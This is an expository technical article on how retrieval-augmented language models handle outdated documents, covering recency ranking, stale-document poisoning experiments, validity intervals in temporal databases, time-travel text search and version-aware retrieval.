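A program first matched sentences from two successive snapshots of the same article and picked out the pairs that differed. This gave 3.7 million pairs, most of which showed no change of fact. Simple rules removed about three quarters of them, such as pairs that differed only by a spelling correction or the replacement of "he" with a name. In the remaining pairs, the program struck through deleted words and underlined added ones, and a small language model classified whether a fact had changed. Ouyang and colleagues had trained the model on about 2,000 pairs labelled by three people, and it was right 96.8% of the time.

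Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a question for each remaining pair, taking the current answer from the new sentence and the outdated answer from the old one. One question is about who holds the post of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The answer changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde between the June and July snapshots. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, including the superseded versions of each article.

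Editors sometimes change a sentence because it was never true, not because the world changed, and the pair of old and new sentences looks the same in both cases. Some questions are also about the upkeep of the page, such as which match the Jamaican football team had played when an editor last updated the players' statistics.

### Filtering by date also removes current documents

The HoH search engine matches keywords and can apply a Gaussian decay. Ouyang and colleagues do not report the width of the decay. They counted how often the first five results included a document with the current answer, and how often they included one with the outdated answer. They repeated the count for passages, using a standard embedding model and two published methods that take dates into account, TempRALM and MRAG.

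| Ranking | Questions with a current result | Questions with an outdated result |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, no decay | 87% | 88% |
| Documents, Gaussian decay | 70% | 50% |
| Passages, standard embedding model | 73% | 55% |
| Passages, TempRALM | 47% | 24% |
| Passages, MRAG | 32% | 6% |

Decay removed many outdated documents, but it also removed the current document for about one question in six. MRAG almost eliminated outdated passages but lost more than half of the current ones. This is probably because the snapshots are at most five months apart. A decay steep enough to separate an August version from a September one will also push down a correct page that nobody has edited since June.

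The losses might be smaller in a company whose document versions are years apart, because a slower decay would be enough to separate old versions from new ones. But the company's correct documents may also be years old.

### One outdated passage in the prompt

Ouyang and colleagues also chose the passages themselves instead of running a search. The prompt contained the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to give an up-to-date answer or reply "Unsure". A correct answer scored 1, "Unsure" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, so the total is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than "Unsure" only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

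Llama-3.1-70B scored 89.1 when given the right passage and one irrelevant passage, and still scored 88.0 with six irrelevant passages. It scored only 73.0 when given the right passage and one outdated passage. GPT-4o, tested on 1,000 questions, dropped from 89.5 to 65.5.

The order of the two passages mattered as well, and not in the same way for every model.

| Model | Newest first | Most relevant first | Newest last |
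|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.9 | 73.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 50.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 33.9 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 65.5 | 71.4 |

All three columns used the same text and dates, so a model that chose by comparing dates would have scored about the same in each. Instead, the Llama models seem to prefer the first passage, and Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o the last. Sorting passages newest first would therefore help one model and harm another. When Ouyang and colleagues added five irrelevant passages, GPT-4o's preference nearly disappeared (60.9 with the newest first, 61.4 with the newest last) and Llama-3.1-8B's reversed (32.5 with the newest first, 39.9 with the newest last). The preferences of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B remained.

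Retrieving only the outdated passage is worse than retrieving nothing. Llama-3.1-70B answered wrongly 83% of the time when it was given an outdated passage and an irrelevant one. With no passages at all, it answered wrongly 29% of the time and usually replied "Unsure".

All of these models date from 2024, and current ones may depend much less on order. The 2026 office benchmark by Lee and colleagues gave much newer models their records in chronological order, so its results don't show whether the effect persists. A company can easily check by giving its own model the same passages in both orders and comparing the answers.

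### Rerankers that prefer recent dates

Some systems use a language model to reorder search results before another model writes the answer. This reranker may favour recent documents even without instructions to do so. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* by adding invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages.

Fang and colleagues had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then dated the top passage 1926, the next 1927, and so on to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the passages again. The average date of the first ten results was 0.8 to 4.8 years later in the second ranking, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

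These shifts probably overstate the bias. The top ten passages initially had the ten oldest dates, so even a random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. Fang and colleagues do not report a control in which the models reranked the passages without dates.

Their other experiment used pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. They gave the passage a model preferred a date in 1980 and the other a date in 2025. Llama-3-8B then changed its preference in 25% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. A useful comparison would have been to give both passages the same date, since some models might have switched then too. Larger models switched less on average, but every model switched in some cases. These too are models from 2024 or earlier.

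A reranker biased toward newer dates would count the date twice in a system that already applies a decay function. It would also rank a document higher after somebody reset its date by correcting a typo.

### Prices, rotas, statutes and copied files

None of these studies tests the documents for which recency seems most and least suitable, so the following cases rest on reasoning alone.

A monthly price list is close to ideal for ranking newer documents higher, because each list is complete and replaces the one before, and employees usually want today's price. The method still fails if the January list is already in the index in December, or if the newest document is a discount that applies to only one customer.

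An on-call rota, which shows which engineer handles emergencies, goes out of date every week, so old rotas are nearly useless for finding out who is on call tonight. But if the team publishes each rota on the Thursday before it starts, the newest rota gives the wrong engineer from Thursday to Sunday. A decay function therefore has to use each rota's start date and ignore rotas that have not started.

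Ranking newer documents higher works poorly for statutes. An act from 1998 may still be fully in force, yet rank below last month's newsletter summarising it. Favouring new text can mislead readers even when the law has changed, because an amending act often contains little more than an instruction to replace "30 days" with "60 days" in a certain section. The reader needs the old act to know what the deadline applies to. Long-standing company policies, such as the unchanged rail travel rule of 2014, have the same problem to a lesser degree.

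Ranking newer documents higher does the most damage when an old text is saved as a new file. Suppose somebody saves a new copy of the 2023 travel policy on 10 December 2026, and the index uses that day as the copy's date. An employee asks for the current limit the same day, and the collection also contains a month-old memo of little relevance. The table shows the scores with the 180-day half-life and with the 632-day half-life estimated from the policy's history.

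| Document | Age | Relevance | 180-day half-life | 632-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day policy (correct) | 527 days | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 30-day policy, original file | 1,439 days | 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| 30-day policy, copied today | 0 days | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Memo | 30 days | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

With the longer half-life, the correct policy again ranks above the memo and well above the original of the old policy. The copy ranks first with either half-life, though without decay it would have tied with the correct policy.

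## Deciding whether an old document still applies

*Applicability* is whether a statement in a document holds on the reference date, meaning whether that date falls within the statement's validity interval. It does not depend on the file's age. Saving the 2023 travel policy as a new file puts it at the top of a recency ranking but does not bring the 30-day limit back into force.

### A blood test in March 2017

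In German law, the newest text of a statute can give the wrong answer about events that happened before the statute changed. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested language models on 312 questions about statutes that had changed. In one question, a police officer stops a driver on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood test without asking a judge, although a judge is available. Since 24 August 2017 the police have been allowed to order such tests themselves for certain traffic offences, but the older version governs this case and makes the order unlawful. In another question, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The auditor's liability was capped at €1 million at the time, so the company cannot recover the full loss, as it could under today's cap of €1.5 million.

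Neither question asks for historical law, so an assistant has to notice that the reference date in the facts of the case matters. On 113 such questions, each about a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory and 64% with web search. It reached 79% or 81%, depending on the search method, when software first removed every version of the law that was not in force on the date of the facts. The memory score is low partly because the model declined to answer 25 of the questions. The filtered systems also searched a curated collection of statutes, which web search did not, so their advantage over web search can't be attributed entirely to date filtering. But accuracy dropped substantially on a subset of questions when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter.

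Even a complete set of dates may not settle which version of a policy applies. Suppose an employee's trip ended on 20 June 2025 and the employee submits the expenses on 25 July, 35 days later. The claim is late under the limit in force when the trip ended but on time under the limit in force at submission. Unless the policy specifies whether the new limit covers earlier trips, someone in Finance has to decide. Legal researchers have long recognised this problem. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) point out in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* that LegalRuleML, a format for writing legal rules as data, records separately when a rule is in force and when it applies.

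### What a writing date and today's date leave open

Finance wrote the 30-day limit and the address of the expenses office on the same day, but by December 2026 only the limit is out of date. A rule that uses only the writing date and today's date will misclassify one of these statements, because it has to treat both the same way.

An assistant needs another premise, about when the limit ends, to conclude either that the limit has lapsed or that it still applies.

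The extra premise can be a guess about how long such statements usually last. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, proposed predicting how long a fact will remain true, so that a model can discard the facts most likely to have changed. The random-change model from the discussion of half-lives gives a crude version. If policies last 912 days on average, the probability that a policy still applies at age *t* is e^(−*t*/912). On 10 December 2026 that gives

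- 30-day policy, 1,439 days old: 0.21
- 60-day policy, 527 days old: 0.56
- rail travel rule of 2014: under 0.01

The rail rule still applies, but the model estimates a near-zero probability that it does. Estimates like these could help a company decide which pages to check first, but someone would still need to check them. Better evidence of whether a page applies would be an expiry date in the text, a replacement document with an effective date, a notice of repeal, or a recent confirmation by the page's owner.

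### Stale-document poisoning

An outdated document can make a model wrongly answer a question that it answers correctly with no document. Researchers who measured this in September 2026 call it *stale-document poisoning*, although nobody has planted the document. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official position had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each has a current answer and a superseded one.

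The researchers first asked each question without a document. If *E* is the set of questions that a model got right, then

poisoning rate = (questions in *E* that it gets wrong with the outdated document) / (questions in *E*)

This excludes errors the model would have made anyway. Unclear answers count as wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 185 of 200.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. The neutral version gave the year and the outdated recommendation under the heading "Retrieved documentation". Other versions called the documentation "most current", told the model to follow it over any conflicting prior knowledge, or did both.

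| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" heading | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral heading, instruction to follow | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" heading, instruction to follow | 66% | 76% |

Adding the instruction to the neutral prompt turned 19 right answers into wrong ones in each model and corrected none. The false "most current" label had a clear effect on Qwen when the prompt did not include the instruction. A developer who puts retrieved passages under a heading like "latest company information" could cause the same error without noticing.

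These rates come from about 50 medical questions per model and the smallest models in the study. With the neutral prompt, the rates in the other three domains were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen.

The rates also don't carry over to a private travel policy. A model cannot correctly state the company's expenses limit without a document, except by chance, so the question would never be included in *E*. If the search returns only the 2023 policy, the model has no better answer from its training, and it will probably give 30 days as the limit far more often than these percentages indicate.

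The researchers also replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones and kept the instruction to follow the documents. Six Qwen and Llama models then each gave the current answer to 86 or 87 of the 87 questions. They corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without documents, and no right answer became wrong. The models readily use documents, whether or not the documents still apply.

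### GPT-5.5's 74 medical failures

GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, then got 74 of those (89%) wrong when given an outdated one. Compared with the neutral rates of 30% and 37%, this would mean that a much stronger model is much easier to mislead.

That comparison is probably unfair. The appendix with the GPT-5.5 result doesn't specify the prompt, but the results for the open models across all four domains come from the harshest version, with the "most current" heading and the instruction to follow the document. GPT-5.5 most likely received the same wording. If so, it followed an instruction to trust the document over its own knowledge, which is arguably what the user asked for, and the result doesn't show how the model behaves when a search simply returns an old page.

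GPT-5.5 failed much less often in other domains, on 12 of 46 legal questions, 2 of 18 about software and 2 of 15 about platform policy. Among the open models, larger ones did not reliably fail less often under this prompt. Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest failure rate, 17% on software, and the highest, 91% on medicine, where the 8-billion-parameter version had 66%.

Developers often instruct real assistants to answer only from the retrieved passages, so the harsh condition is plausible. They have good reason to do this, because the restriction is meant to stop a model from inventing answers. They could keep the restriction and add an exception for passages that may no longer apply, though the experiments did not test such a prompt.

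### Recognising an outdated document and following it anyway

In a separate prompt, the researchers gave the two small models the date of each medical document and the date of the question, and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen labelled 86 of the current recommendations current, but it labelled 76 of the outdated ones uncertain and only one superseded.

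Questioning the document did little to improve either model's answers. Llama had labelled the document superseded for all 53 questions in its main comparison, yet it got 35 of them wrong when told to follow the document. Qwen had expressed uncertainty about the document for 49 of its questions and got 36 wrong. The models gave the label and the answer in separate prompts, so the prompt for the answer did not include Llama's label. A system that asks a model to assess its sources therefore has to act on the assessment, such as by removing the document or changing the instruction.

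### The same document on two different days

Outdated and current documents differ in more than their dates, so the researchers ran a more controlled test on 50 reversals. They kept the question, the old document and the two answer options the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. For the travel policy, the model would read the 30-day rule and choose between 30 and 60 days, once as of 1 June 2025 and once as of 1 August 2025.

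One of the three versions gave only the dates. The other two also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a table. The score is the percentage of old answers on the earlier date minus the percentage on the later date. A model that always switches correctly scores 100, and one that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
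|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the end was stated, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases with either the sentence or the table. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases with the sentence and all 50 with the table. When given only dates, the two models switched correctly in 6 and 7 cases. The small models often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, which is a concern for companies that run small models on their own machines.

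The researchers conclude that capable models can apply a stated rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. But two dates don't determine when a recommendation lapsed, so a model could pass the dates-only version of the test only if it remembered the change from its training. Nobody could pass that version for an unfamiliar company policy. When the end date is stated, the model only has to check which of two dates comes first. The test is therefore good evidence that the end date is the missing information, but weaker evidence of a flaw in how the models reason.

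### Swapping the model's record of the date

The researchers also tested whether the date caused the switch by changing the internal activations of the two large models. Activations are the long lists of numbers with which a language model represents each piece of the prompt, and the model recalculates them at each layer. The researchers ran a question twice, once with a date on which the old evidence applied and once with a later date on which it didn't. They then copied the activations for the date from the earlier-date run into the later-date run and changed nothing else. If the date determines the choice, this should make the model more likely to give the old answer.

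In the first layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the swap moved the balance between the two answers by 23.08 points on the model's internal scale, almost the same as the 23.07 points from changing the date in the prompt. Copying the activations for the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, moved it by only 0.04.

The close match is not very impressive, because the first layer's activations for a date contain little besides the date, so copying them is much like retyping it. The effect at the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, is more interesting. In Qwen, 54% of the effect had reached that position by layer 59 of 80, and 90% by layer 75.

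The researchers also traced part of the effect to certain attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The same heads were active when the models compared two dates with no document involved, or compared a number with a threshold. In Llama-3.1-70B, one group of heads accounted for 39% of the effect in the applicability task, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the numerical comparison. The models seem to treat a stated end of validity as an ordinary comparison, with no special mechanism for outdated evidence. The analysis used at most 20 questions per model, all of which the model handled correctly on both dates, so it does not explain why models fail.

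### Re-ranking by date

The last experiment tried to keep outdated documents out of the prompt. For each question the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. A re-ranker took the four documents most similar to the question and scored them by

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions supersession

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The table compares the rate of poisoned answers under similarity search and after re-ranking.

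| Questions and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, the gain was 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four improvements were statistically significant, but more than half of the answers still failed. Without dates, no change was significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any domain, which is worse than ignoring dates. Dates could become incorrect when a wiki migration resets every page's date or when someone fixes a typo in a superseded file.

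The newest document in this collection was always the right one, so the test cannot show how the formula would handle the 2014 rail rule or the auditor's question about October 2023.

### How far the poisoning results reach

Each document in the poisoning tests contains only a heading and a single recommendation. A real policy page has an author, a version number, links and perhaps a banner saying that it has been replaced, any of which might help a model detect that the page is out of date. In a longer document, however, these signs could be easier to miss. The main tests also put only one document in the prompt, so they don't measure the effect of passage order that appeared when Wikipedia passages from different months were presented together.

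The paired test has two further weaknesses. Its four models date from 2024, and they chose between only two answers, whereas a free-text answer can mix old and new information. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models an old medical recommendation with evidence from the revised guideline and asked for the updated recommendation. In 1,709 such cases, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the revision 98.0% of the time but included every change only 77.9% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B recognised the revision 94.1% of the time and included every change 59.6% of the time.

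Omissions are not always harmful, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, mostly from a small Qwen model, and judged 144 incomplete. Of those 144, 61 were clinically wrong. An office assistant might likewise give the new 60-day limit but attach a condition from the 30-day policy, and a two-option test would score that answer as a correct switch.

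### Newer models and a missing end date

Shah and colleagues ran a test close to the paired test on newer models, but had the models review answers instead of writing them. They used 48 internet standards, each replaced by a later one. Each answer cited the old standard, and the model had to decide whether the citation was current on a given date. The researchers then moved the date to before the replacement existed, which made the same answer correct.

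GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 handled this well when they were given the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations and wrongly objected to none of the answers with the earlier date. Claude, the weakest of the three, caught 37 and wrongly objected to three. When they were given a line from the publisher's record stating the old standard's status on the date in question, all three caught all 48 and made no wrong objections.

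The models did much worse with only the citation than with both texts. A pilot with 24 standards scored each model on the share of outdated citations it caught minus the share of wrong objections to earlier dates. With only the citation, Gemini scored 46 percentage points and Claude 21. With both texts, they scored 92 and 71. Even the lower scores may partly reflect the models' memory of famous public standards, which wouldn't help with an internal policy.

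In the pilot, Qwen2.5-32B flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the strong models, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 that were correct on their date. It was flagging standards because they were old, without checking whether they applied on the date in question. An assistant like that would wrongly tell the auditor that the 30-day limit was out of date for October 2023.

A stated boundary can mislead a model if the record behind it is incomplete. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. Gemini caught 23 of these with no record but 1 with the faulty record, and GPT-5.5 caught 23 and 9, although both models had been given the newer standard. Rewording the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. With a warning that the record might be incomplete, Gemini caught 22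 and GPT-5.5 caught 23, but the models then also flagged some older standards that a newer one had amended without replacing.

### Favouring the most confident document

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to resolve conflicts without any statement of validity. Their method changes how a model picks each word of its answer. It first asks the model, for each document separately, whether that document contains enough information to answer the question, and takes the probability of "yes" as *q*. While writing, it also measures how sharply each document alone points to one next word, which gives a second score *c*. The document with the highest *q* + *c* counts as the best and the one with the lowest as the worst. The score of each candidate word is then

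score with all documents + *ε* × (score with the best − score with the worst)

where *ε* is the gap between the two documents' confidence scores, capped at 1. The method needs no extra training.

Li and colleagues built DRQA, a test set of 568 questions about invented companies. Each question comes with one correct document and others that are outdated, mistaken or irrelevant. The outdated ones are six months to three years old, use the present tense and carry no label such as "archived".

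| Model | 5 documents, ordinary | 5 documents, new method | 10 documents, ordinary | 10 documents, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

The method gave the best result in 28 of 30 settings, including those from four public question sets where most gains were below one point. Nearly all the benefit came from *q*. With five documents and the smallest model, *q* alone worked as well as the full method, while *c* alone did worse than ordinary decoding.

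Neither score measures whether a document still applies. Both versions of the travel policy contain enough information to answer a question about the limit, so both should get a *q* close to 1, while an irrelevant memo should get a *q* close to 0. The method would then favour whichever version scored slightly higher and push the answer away from the memo. Li and colleagues don't report separate results for outdated documents, so the gains could come entirely from avoiding mistaken or irrelevant ones.

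DRQA is also an odd test of reasoning about dates. It was meant to make a document's date the main sign of its age, but it does not give models the date field. In the ten-document version, at least 786 of the 1,136 outdated documents mention their own date in the text, while none of the 568 correct documents do. A model that chose the document with the newest visible date would therefore always choose a wrong one.

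The accuracy figures are low, given that picking at random among the correct, outdated and mistaken answers in a set of five would be right a third of the time. The grading may explain part of this, because a language model judged only the first sentence of each answer and counted refusals as wrong. In one published example, Qwen3.5-2B began by pointing out a discrepancy between the documents and scored zero. With the new method, it committed to the right answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from committing to an answer more often. A reply that mentions the conflict could well be more useful to an employee with two conflicting policies on file.

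## Validity intervals in databases and search

Language models choose between an old rule and a new one far more reliably when the prompt states the date the old one ended. Software can supply that date only if somebody has stored it in a searchable form. Database researchers developed methods for doing this in the 1980s and 1990s, and some recent retrieval systems apply similar methods to documents.

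### Valid time and transaction time

Snodgrass and Ahn (1985), in *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, separated two notions of time that earlier work had defined in conflicting ways. *Valid time* is the time during which a fact holds in the world, so a validity interval is a stretch of valid time. *Transaction time* is the time during which a database contains the fact. In their example, a university promotes a lecturer to full professor on 1 December 1982 but does not enter the promotion in its database until 15 December.

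A database that keeps only transaction time can reproduce what it contained on 10 December, when it still listed Merrie as an associate professor, but it cannot record that the promotion began before somebody entered it. A database that keeps only valid time can store the right date, but the correction removes any sign that the database was wrong for two weeks. Snodgrass and Ahn therefore argued for keeping both.

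People supply valid time and can correct it later, while the software sets transaction time automatically and never changes it. For the travel policy's file, the effective date starts a valid-time interval, and the ingestion date starts the transaction-time interval for the index's copy.

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, added support for valid time and transaction time in its 2011 edition. It calls tables with valid time "application-time period tables" and tables with transaction time "system-versioned tables".

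### Three questions about a meal limit

Suppose a company has reimbursed meals up to €50 a day since 1 January 2024. On 15 June 2026, Finance records that the limit will rise to €60 on 1 July. A database that tracks both when a limit applies and when it was recorded then holds three rows.

| Limit | Valid from | Valid until | In the record from | In the record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 1 January 2024 | open | 1 January 2024 | 15 June 2026 |
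| €50 | 1 January 2024 | 1 July 2026 | 15 June 2026 | open |
| €60 | 1 July 2026 | open | 15 June 2026 | open |

Each "until" date is the first day after the interval ends, so the last day of the €50 limit is 30 June. On 15 June the software kept the original row but marked it as no longer part of the current record, and added two new rows.

If an employee now asks for the limit in force on 20 June 2026, the software picks the one of the two rows in the current record whose validity interval contains that date. The answer is €50, even though the database already contained the new limit on that day. The same procedure gives €60 for 3 July.

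An auditor might instead ask what limit the system would have given on 10 June for 3 July. The software then uses only the rows that were in the record on 10 June. There was one, which gives €50. That was not the limit on 3 July, but it was the best answer available on 10 June. If an employee complains that the assistant promised the wrong limit, the company can see that the search worked and that Finance had not yet recorded the change. With valid time alone, the company could not distinguish this from a search error.

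### What an open end means

The auditor's answer depends on how the software interprets the word "open" in the first row. *On the Semantics of “Now” in Databases* (Clifford, Dyreson and colleagues, 1997) showed that the common interpretations all cause problems.

Many temporal databases put "now" in the end field. If Jane has been an assistant professor since 1 June and today is 9 July, her interval runs from 1 June to 9 July and grows by one day each day. A query for who will be employed tomorrow therefore leaves her out. Under the same interpretation, the system on 10 June had no meal limit for 3 July.

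Others write "forever", which in SQL is a date about 8,000 years away. With that date, the auditor gets the answer €50, but the record also implies that Jane will never leave. When she leaves, the new end date contradicts the old record instead of adding detail to it.

An end date of "now" also fails for changes recorded in advance. If Finance had entered the €60 limit this way, its interval on 20 June would have started on 1 July and ended on 20 June, so it would have been empty. An employee who asked that day about the limit for 3 July would have got no answer, because the €50 limit ended on 1 July.

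An open-ended interval shows only that nobody has recorded an end. To conclude that the limit still applies, one must also assume that people record every change by the time it takes effect. Clifford and colleagues call this the punctuality assumption and note that it often fails. If Finance changes the limit in a meeting but does not update the database, the interval stays open and the old limit still looks current.

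Some systems label the open end of an interval "until changed". Clifford and colleagues keep that phrase for transaction time, where it is literally true because a row stays in the record until the database changes it, and the database always reflects its own changes. In valid time the label can be misleading, because Finance can change a meal limit without updating the database.

Their own solution sets an earliest and a latest possible end date. If staff always enter changes within three days, Jane was definitely still employed three days ago. If the university has a retirement age, she may stay until 1 January 2028 at the latest. The record then separates the definite period of employment from the possible one, and the definite period grows each day without anyone updating the record. Under the same three-day rule, a search on 10 December 2026 could treat the €60 limit as definite up to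 7 December and as possible on the 10th.

Few companies could guarantee that their wiki pages follow such a rule. The nearest substitute for "three days ago" is the date someone last confirmed the page, and that date changes only when someone confirms the page again.

### Allen's interval relations

A question may be about a period instead of a single day. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen showed that two intervals can be related in exactly 13 ways. The table below lists seven of them, with the €50 limit as the first interval. Swapping the two intervals in every row except the last gives the other six.

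| The €50 limit... | Condition | Example of the other period |
|---|---|---|
| is before | It ends before the other starts | A trip from 10 to 12 July 2026 |
| meets | It ends just as the other starts | The €60 limit |
| overlaps | It starts first and ends partway through the other | A trip from 28 June to 3 July 2026 |
| contains | It starts first and ends last | A trip from 3 to 5 June 2026 |
| is started by | Both start together and it ends last | The calendar year 2024 |
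| is finished by | It starts first and both end together | The second quarter of 2026 |
| equals | Both start and end together | A catering contract with the same dates |

The trip from 28 June to 3 July is the case an assistant is most likely to get wrong. A search for the limit in force on the departure date returns only €50, although €60 probably applies to the last three days. The search has to return every limit whose interval includes any day of the trip.

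*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TDBench, a benchmark that uses all 13 relations to generate questions. A program writes each relation as an SQL condition, such as one requiring that a term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The database returns the answer (Michel Temer, if the query is about Brazil's president), and a language model puts the query into ordinary English. When the data change, the program can produce new questions and answers automatically.

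Kim and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, and graded both each answer and its dates. On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, the models named the right person or thing 56.9% of the time on average, but only 35.2% of the answers also had the right dates. On questions about marriage law, the figures were 83.5% and 40.7%.

The models also did poorly when the prompt contained the relevant database rows mixed with irrelevant ones. On questions with a single answer, the best model was right 69.1% of the time. The models did worst on "contains" and "overlaps", which require checking both a start and an end. Current models would probably do much better, but a database makes these comparisons exactly and with very little computation, so there is little reason to use a language model for them.

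In another technique the benchmark borrows from databases, a designer can declare that a combination of fields has only one value at any given time. For example, a country and an office together determine who holds the office. A company could declare the same for a policy and a group of staff, and the software could then flag two meal limits for the same staff on the same day.

TDBench counts a row as current if the row has started and its end field is empty. On 20 June 2026, this rule would find no current meal limit, because the €50 row already has an end date and the €60 row has not started. It would be safer to test whether today's date falls within the row's interval, treating an empty end field as a date not yet known.

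### Searching text as of a date

Database rows have fields for dates, while documents are long and change a little at a time. *A Time Machine for Text Search* (Berberich, Bedathur and colleagues, 2007) adapts a keyword index so that a user can search a collection as it stood on a chosen day. In one of its examples, a journalist wants to find what politicians said the day after a scandal broke, but most of the relevant web pages have since disappeared.

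An ordinary keyword index keeps a list for every word. Each entry in the list names a document and gives a score for how prominent the word is there. Berberich and colleagues added an interval to each entry:

(document, score, [start, end))

Each version of a document has a validity interval, which runs from the day the version appeared until the next one replaced it. A query consists of keywords and a date. The search reads the list of document versions for each keyword, skips those whose interval does not contain the date, and ranks the rest. The ranking takes into account how rare each keyword was in the collection around that date, since a word that is common today may have been rare then.

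Indexing every version of each document works but creates a huge index, because each version adds an entry for every word in it. The English Wikipedia from 2001 to 2005 had about 892,000 articles in 14 million versions, which needed 8.6 billion entries.

Most edits barely change a word's score, so the system merges runs of similar entries. If "expenses" scores 2.00, 2.01 and 1.99 in three successive versions, one entry with a score of 2.00 can cover all three. The system goes through the versions in order, extending a run as long as a single score stays within a chosen percentage of every score in it, and then starts a new entry. Allowing an error of 1% cut the Wikipedia index to 19% of its original size, and on average 98% of the top 100 results stayed the same. Allowing 10% cut the index to 4% of its original size.

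Merging applies to each word separately and only while the word remains in the document, so it cannot blend a €50 limit with a €60 one. When Finance replaces "50" with "60", the entry for "50" ends that day and an entry for "60" begins.

The search still has to read a whole list to find the few entries for one date. Berberich and colleagues therefore split the timeline into sections and stored a shorter list for each. An entry whose interval crosses a boundary goes into both lists. In a small example with ten entries, splitting the list after the earliest period lets a search of that period read only the three entries it needs, but two entries have to be stored twice.

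Search is fastest with a separate list for every period in which nothing changes, but storing all those lists takes enormous space. The compromise on Wikipedia was the smallest set of lists that never required more than 10% extra reading.

| How the timeline is split | Entries stored | Average entries read per word |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.38 billion | 30,187 |
| At most 10% extra reading | 3.8 billion | 3,307 |
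| At every change | 54.8 billion | 3,132 |

The compromise stores about ten times as much data as a single list but reads about a ninth as much. A company's collection is usually far smaller than Wikipedia's, so simpler methods would probably be enough.

The intervals in this index record when a text was the latest version, not when its contents applied. If Finance publishes a page on 15 June with the words "€60 from 1 July", a search as of 20 June returns that page, but the €50 limit that still applied that day is in the previous version. Time-travel search therefore shows the auditor what staff could have read, but someone still has to work out which limit was in force.

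### Searching one version at a time

VersionRAG, the system that Stuhlmann and colleagues built for documents with many versions, applies a similar restriction to an AI assistant. When it builds the index, it identifies each file's document and version, puts the versions in order, and labels every chunk. A language model then identifies which document and version a question is about, and the system searches only chunks with those labels, so the PyTorch 2.1 page cannot outrank the 2.0 page on a question about 2.0.

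Labels alone do not help with a question such as "When was this setting added?" The PYTHON_PRESITE setting appears in the manual for Python 3.13 but not in the manual for 3.12, and neither page mentions that the setting was added in 3.13. While building the index, VersionRAG compares each version with the next, uses a language model to describe the differences, and stores each description as a separate entry.

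On the software questions, the full system got 84.2% to 94.4% right, depending on the language model, compared with 34% to 58% for plain similarity search. Most of the gain came from the document and version labels. With GPT-5.4-mini, filtering on those labels scored 85.5% without any graph. The system with its graph but no stored changes scored 86.1%, which is not a significant difference. Storing the changes raised the score to 94.4%. A company whose employees mainly ask what a rule says could therefore get most of the benefit by adding two fields to its existing index.

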